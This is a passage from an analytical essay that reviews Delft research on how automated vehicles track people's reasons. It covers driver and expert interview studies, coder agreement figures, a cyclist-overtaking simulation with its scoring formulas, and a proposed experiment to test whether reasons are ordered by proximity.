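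Law may be a better model for regulators. Grant (2014), in an Oxford thesis on how judges reason, argues that incommensurable values leave a range of reasonable decisions, and that even a large improvement to one option may not make it uniquely correct. The authority of law can sometimes supply a conclusive reason to choose one option. If either route is reasonable and the city then votes for the main road, the vote creates a new reason for the taxi to go that way. Designers would then have to stop the taxi from counting clean air a second time, because doing so could override the rule the city made to settle the conflict.

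The choice also has to last for the whole journey. Suppose the taxi starts towards the main road, switches to the street, and then switches back after driving an extra kilometre. If the main road and the street are on a par, the extra kilometre may be too small a change to make the main road worse than the street. Each switch is then permissible on its own, but the taxi ends up on a worse version of the route it first chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for someone who gives up a legal career for music and then returns to a slightly worse legal career. It also reports Anders Herlitz's objection that models like Chang's, which bring in new reasons when the first ones don't settle the choice, can allow such losses unless they include further conditions. For a taxi, one such condition could be to keep to the chosen route unless something important changes.

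## What studies of drivers, experts and simulated vehicles show

Designers need to know which reasons people have and whether cars respond to them, regardless of whether they rank those reasons by proximity or weigh them against each other. Since 2020, researchers at Delft have studied both questions by interviewing drivers and experts and simulating cars in traffic. In most of this work, they sort reasons into four levels, from moral or normative to operational, and focus much less on their order.

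### What Tesla drivers said

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, asked whether drivers feel safer in a car and trust it more when it tracks their reasons. They used 99 of 103 existing interviews with users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a level 2 system. The original interviewers had recruited the drivers through social media and spoken to them over Zoom.

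The researchers looked for reasons in the drivers' answers to open questions. A program searched the transcripts for words about accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane, and kept a passage if a word such as "safe" or "trust" followed closely. The researchers then read each passage and judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. If it had, they counted the driver's reason as tracked. The table shows their total counts for the four driving tasks.

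| What the driver expressed | Reason tracked | Reason not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

These are counts of passages, so one talkative driver may appear several times. Still, whenever drivers said they felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they expected.

The method probably exaggerates this relationship. The researchers judged tracking from the same passages in which drivers said how they felt, and drivers who felt unsafe are likely to describe the car doing something they did not want. A separate record of the car's movements would allow a fairer test, and Suryana and colleagues recommend using one in future.

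The exceptions are more informative. In 13 passages, drivers felt safe although the researchers judged that the car had not tracked their reasons. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator to override any sudden braking. Another braked by hand whenever the car was slow to react to a stop sign. In both cases the driver compensated for the car's shortcomings, and together they did what the driver wanted. The Delft theory applies tracking to the whole sociotechnical system, so it could count these cases as successful tracking.

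A third driver said the car would move into a lane that looked no faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers coded this as a failure to track because the driver did not expect the manoeuvre. But if the driver wanted to arrive sooner, the car served that more distal reason by going against a more proximal expectation. It also did what Veluwenkamp would recommend, since it responded to the actual traffic rather than the driver's mistaken belief about it.

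The study cannot show how common such cases are, because the researchers coded only drivers' tactical and operational reasons, not their longer-term plans or the reasons of manufacturers, regulators and other road users. All the drivers had also joined a trial of one company's software, so they may have been unusually tolerant of its mistakes.

### What drivers say and what they do

Interviews are also limited because drivers' stated intentions do not always match their behaviour, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues report from the wider Delft project. Anyone designing a car to track intentions therefore has to decide what counts as evidence of them. If a driver says she will watch the road but then looks at her phone, a car that relies on what she said will leave the supervision to her, while one that relies on her behaviour will warn her or slow down.

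The proximity scale does not help with this choice, since the analyst must already know the driver's reasons to use it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio inferred from behaviour what the driver in the 2016 crash had wanted.

In his June 2026 dissertation, Suryana combined drivers' reports with data from a driving simulator. He concludes that the simulator data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events, such as an encounter with another vehicle, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. This is plausible because a record of steering and braking does not show whether a driver understands the car or accepts responsibility for it.

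He limited his studies of drivers to one reason, safety, because evaluating every possible reason at once was not feasible. This is a sensible way to begin measuring tracking, but studying one reason cannot test an ordering of reasons, which needs at least two.

### Thirteen kinds of reason

The 2025 interviews with experts on automated vehicles covered many more reasons. Suryana and colleagues invited 35 experts and interviewed the 18 who accepted. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. The researchers asked them which factors, including moral ones, an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre.

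They sorted the answers into thirteen categories. Some, such as safety, efficiency, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, are familiar from earlier discussions of the scale. Others are less obvious. For example, one expert worried that lanes reserved for automated vehicles would exclude people who could not afford one. Another said a car would have to adapt to local expectations, because a Dutch cyclist usually keeps going until a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, while people in California might think this wrong.

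Most categories appeared on more than one level. Safety appeared on all four. Compliance with rules appeared on three, because experts wanted cars to respect the law, to behave like a predictable "good driver", and to record other vehicles that run red lights. Efficiency could mean planning a quick route or not hesitating at a junction, so a designer who knows only that a passenger cares about efficiency cannot place that reason on the scale.

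Suryana and colleagues also recorded whose reasons these were. They report that moral reasons tended to be associated with lawmakers, the general public and local communities, while tactical and operational reasons were associated with people closer to the vehicle. They present this as empirical support for the idea of proximity.

The support is weaker than it looks because the researchers' coding scheme already described moral reasons as typically shaped by institutions or society, and strategic reasons as usually belonging to the driver. A link between levels of reasons and people was therefore partly built into the method. The results also include an exception to the original scale, on which operational reasons are the most proximal and designers are distal agents. Experts mentioned operational reasons in five categories, and the researchers named designers as a relevant group in all five,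 twice together with the vehicle's occupants.

### Whether researchers can tell the levels apart

The dissertation contains a later version of the expert study, with figures on how well the researchers agreed when they independently assigned reasons to levels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

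| Level | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Moral | 0.77 |
| Tactical | 0.62 |
| Strategic | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Operational | 0.00 to 0.18 |

The moral and tactical figures each come from one pair of coders. The researchers resolved all their disagreements through discussion, so the published categories reflect a consensus, but another team might reach a different one. Suryana attributes most of the disagreements to ambiguous answers and overlapping themes, since a reason could plausibly be both moral and strategic. Kappa can also be low because coders rarely use a category, and experts gave few operational reasons.

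Still, these researchers knew the theory well, and on two of the four levels they agreed little more than chance would predict. This is the best available evidence on what separates the levels, and it suggests that the definitions are not precise enough for others to apply reliably. A designer who can't tell whether a reason is strategic or operational will also find it hard to say how proximal it is. The imprecision therefore matters even if Mecacci and Santoni de Sio never considered the levels essential, as they could reply.

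The diagram in Suryana's dissertation plots the thirteen categories on two axes, level and timescale, instead of a single line, and uses colour to show whose reasons they are. He finds that considering all three together makes the categories easier to tell apart. This supports the argument for separating whose reason it is from its timescale, as in the grid for the driverless taxi.

### The cyclist, the passenger and the policymaker

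The question about the slow cyclist and the double yellow lines came with a video. The cyclist was travelling at half the car's speed, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting to get to. The researchers asked what would happen next and why.

Five experts predicted that a human driver would take control and overtake the cyclist. Only one expert said that the car should stay behind the cyclist, and that expert was the only specialist in automated vehicle law. The experts' assumptions about the situation also affected their answers. One expected the car to overtake because British law allows drivers to cross the line to pass a very slow cyclist, so following the rules became a reason to overtake.

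The experts then ranked the intentions of three people by importance. The cyclist wanted a safe distance, the passenger wanted to arrive on time, and the policymaker wanted everyone to keep to their lanes. One expert refused to rank them, arguing that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter. Twelve of the other 17 put the cyclist first, and five put the policymaker first.

Suryana reports only how many experts gave each person each rank, but readers can work out the full rankings from these totals because nobody put the passenger first or the cyclist last.

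| Ranking, from most to least important | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 |
| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 |

In these rankings, the experts did not consistently favour either proximal or distal reasons. The cyclist and the passenger are both close to the car's behaviour, while the policymaker is distant from it. An expert who favoured proximal reasons would therefore put the policymaker last, and one who favoured distal reasons would put the policymaker first. Seven experts put the policymaker last, five in the middle and five first. Random placement would put between five and six in each group on average.

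A sample of 17 people is too small to rule out a weak preference for one direction. The question was also about importance and did not mention proximity. But the experts' explanations support the result. The experts favoured the cyclist as the most vulnerable person on the road, and some favoured the policymaker as a representative of the public. They gave the passenger less weight because the car protected him and he only wanted to be punctual.

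The researchers' recommendations became stricter between the two versions of the study. In 2025 they suggested that a car could depart from the law for comfort, efficiency or the environment, provided it fully maintained safety. In the dissertation, the safety of the most vulnerable people comes first, and any departure from the law has to serve the public good and not just the convenience of the car's occupants.

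### A simulated car loses patience

Calvert and Mecacci published the first attempt to model such a conflict mathematically, a conceptual model, in 2020. In their example, a simulated car learns to overtake a cyclist while weighing safety against arriving on time. They did not include the societal values at the far end of the scale in the mathematics, so they could not use the model to test whether a distal value would override a more proximal reason. Suryana calls early formal models of this kind hypothetical and says they make strong assumptions about how reasons lead to decisions.

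His own simulation includes a traffic rule as a policymaker's reason. A supervising program scores the car from 0 to 1 on each person's reasons, where 1 means the car fully satisfies them. He based the distance and time limits on studies of cyclists and drivers.

| Whose reason | Score is 1 if | Otherwise the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: stay in lane | The car is on its own side | *e*^(−0.2*x*), where *x* is the number of metres over the centre line |
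| Driver: arrive soon | The car has followed closely for less than 10 seconds, or is now more than 12 metres behind | *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 10)), where *t* is the time spent following closely, in seconds |
| Cyclist: safety | The car is more than 8 metres away | *e*^(−0.2(8 − *d*)), where *d* is the distance in metres |
| Cyclist: comfort | The car has followed closely for less than 5 seconds, or is now more than 8 metres away | *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 5)), where *t* is the time spent following closely, in seconds |

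The cyclist's overall score is the product of the last two. (The dissertation's third chapter prints the formula for the cyclist's safety with the sign reversed, which would make the score rise above 1 as the car got closer. The table uses the corrected form from the fourth chapter.)

If any score falls below 0.7, the program makes the car plan a new route. The planner may then relax its restriction on the area beyond the centre line. Without the supervising program, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. With the program, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed the line, overtook the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and the cyclist's scores dropped during the manoeuvre and then recovered.

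This shows that a car can respond to several people's reasons once somebody has written a formula for each of them, but not that the car orders those reasons by proximity. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm would have kept the car behind the cyclist, because overtaking conflicts with a more distal traffic law. Suryana's program uses the same threshold for everyone, and the planner relaxes the law when a score is low.

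The result also fits poorly with the dissertation's own recommendation that a vehicle should not break the law merely to serve its occupants. The driver's impatience triggered the new plan, although overtaking also spared the cyclist from being followed.

All four formulas use the same number, 0.2, so going one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score exactly as much as one extra second of waiting lowers an impatient driver's. A policymaker's score does not fall below 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 metres over the line. Suryana notes that designers can adjust the number, but he gives no evidence that a metre and a second are equally important. Kozlovski's objection to invented units applies here too.

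### Choosing between four routes

In the dissertation's fourth chapter, the car compares complete routes. The cyclist rides at 5 kilometres per hour on a two-lane road with a limit of 30, and nothing is coming the other way. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. For each route, the program averages each person's score over the whole journey and combines the averages:

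*S* = *B* × (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃)

Here *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the average scores of the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, and each *w* is the weight the designer gives that person. *B* is a balance factor. It equals 1 when everyone has the same weight, falls as the weights become less equal, and is 0 if anyone has no weight.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind the cyclist scored worst. This is surprising, because Suryana describes the small gap as convenient for the driver but as showing limited regard for the cyclist and the policymaker. Most of his experts had put the cyclist first.

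Averaging probably explains part of the result. A close pass lasts only a moment, so it has little effect on an average over the whole journey, while a car that stays behind annoys both the driver and the cyclist for much longer. But a cyclist who has nearly been hit will not be reassured by a reasonable average distance. Suryana says designers could combine the scores over time in other ways. Using the worst moment, for instance, would give a dangerous pass much more weight.

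The balance factor is meant to discourage designers from excluding anyone, but it has little effect on which route the car chooses. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four routes by the same number. If a designer gave the driver 98 per cent of the weight and the other two people 1 per cent each, the factor would make every score very low, but the car would still choose the same route as it would without the factor. Only a weight of exactly zero makes a difference, because all four routes then score zero and the car has no basis for choosing.

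### How to test the order

These studies test whether cars do what people want in particular situations, and whether programmers can make a simulated car respond to several people at once. Nobody has tested whether people order reasons by proximity, or whether a system that ordered reasons this way would behave as people want. A study could test both in three parts, using the driverless taxi at the blocked junction and the six reasons relevant to its manoeuvre.

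In the first part, participants would watch the taxi pull in behind the cones. For each of the fifteen pairs of reasons, they would then say which reason was closer to what the taxi did, or that they could not compare the two. The researchers would not tell participants whether "closer" meant more recent, simpler or more direct, because the aim is to find out whether people share an idea of proximity.

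If there is a single order, most participants should give similar answers, and few should contradict themselves by ranking reasons in a loop, such as putting the speed limit closer than the passenger's plan to catch a train, the plan closer than the braking threshold, and the threshold closer than the speed limit. Six reasons form twenty groups of three, and someone who chose at random in every pair would produce a loop in five of these groups on average. If the order is only partial, participants should agree that the passenger's wish to stop is closer than her plan, but often say they cannot compare her plan with the speed limit.

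The second part would test whether proximity affects priority. It would use different participants so that the first task did not influence their answers. They would read about conflicts between two reasons and say which one the taxi should follow. The researchers would change one detail at a time and keep the consequences the same. For example, some participants would read that the council set the speed limit this morning, and others that it did so twenty years ago. If the age of a reason matters in itself, the two groups should answer differently. The researchers could then replace the council with the taxi company. If only this second change made a difference, people would be responding to the council's authority rather than its distance from the taxi.

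The third part would test vehicles. Participants would state their intentions before a drive in a simulator, and the simulator would record what they did, since the two may differ. The researchers would change one reason at a time to see whether the car's behaviour changed, then bring two reasons into conflict to see which one the car followed. Changing the age or complexity of anyone's reasons would not affect what Suryana's simulated car does, because his formulas use distances and the time spent behind the cyclist, but not those two properties.
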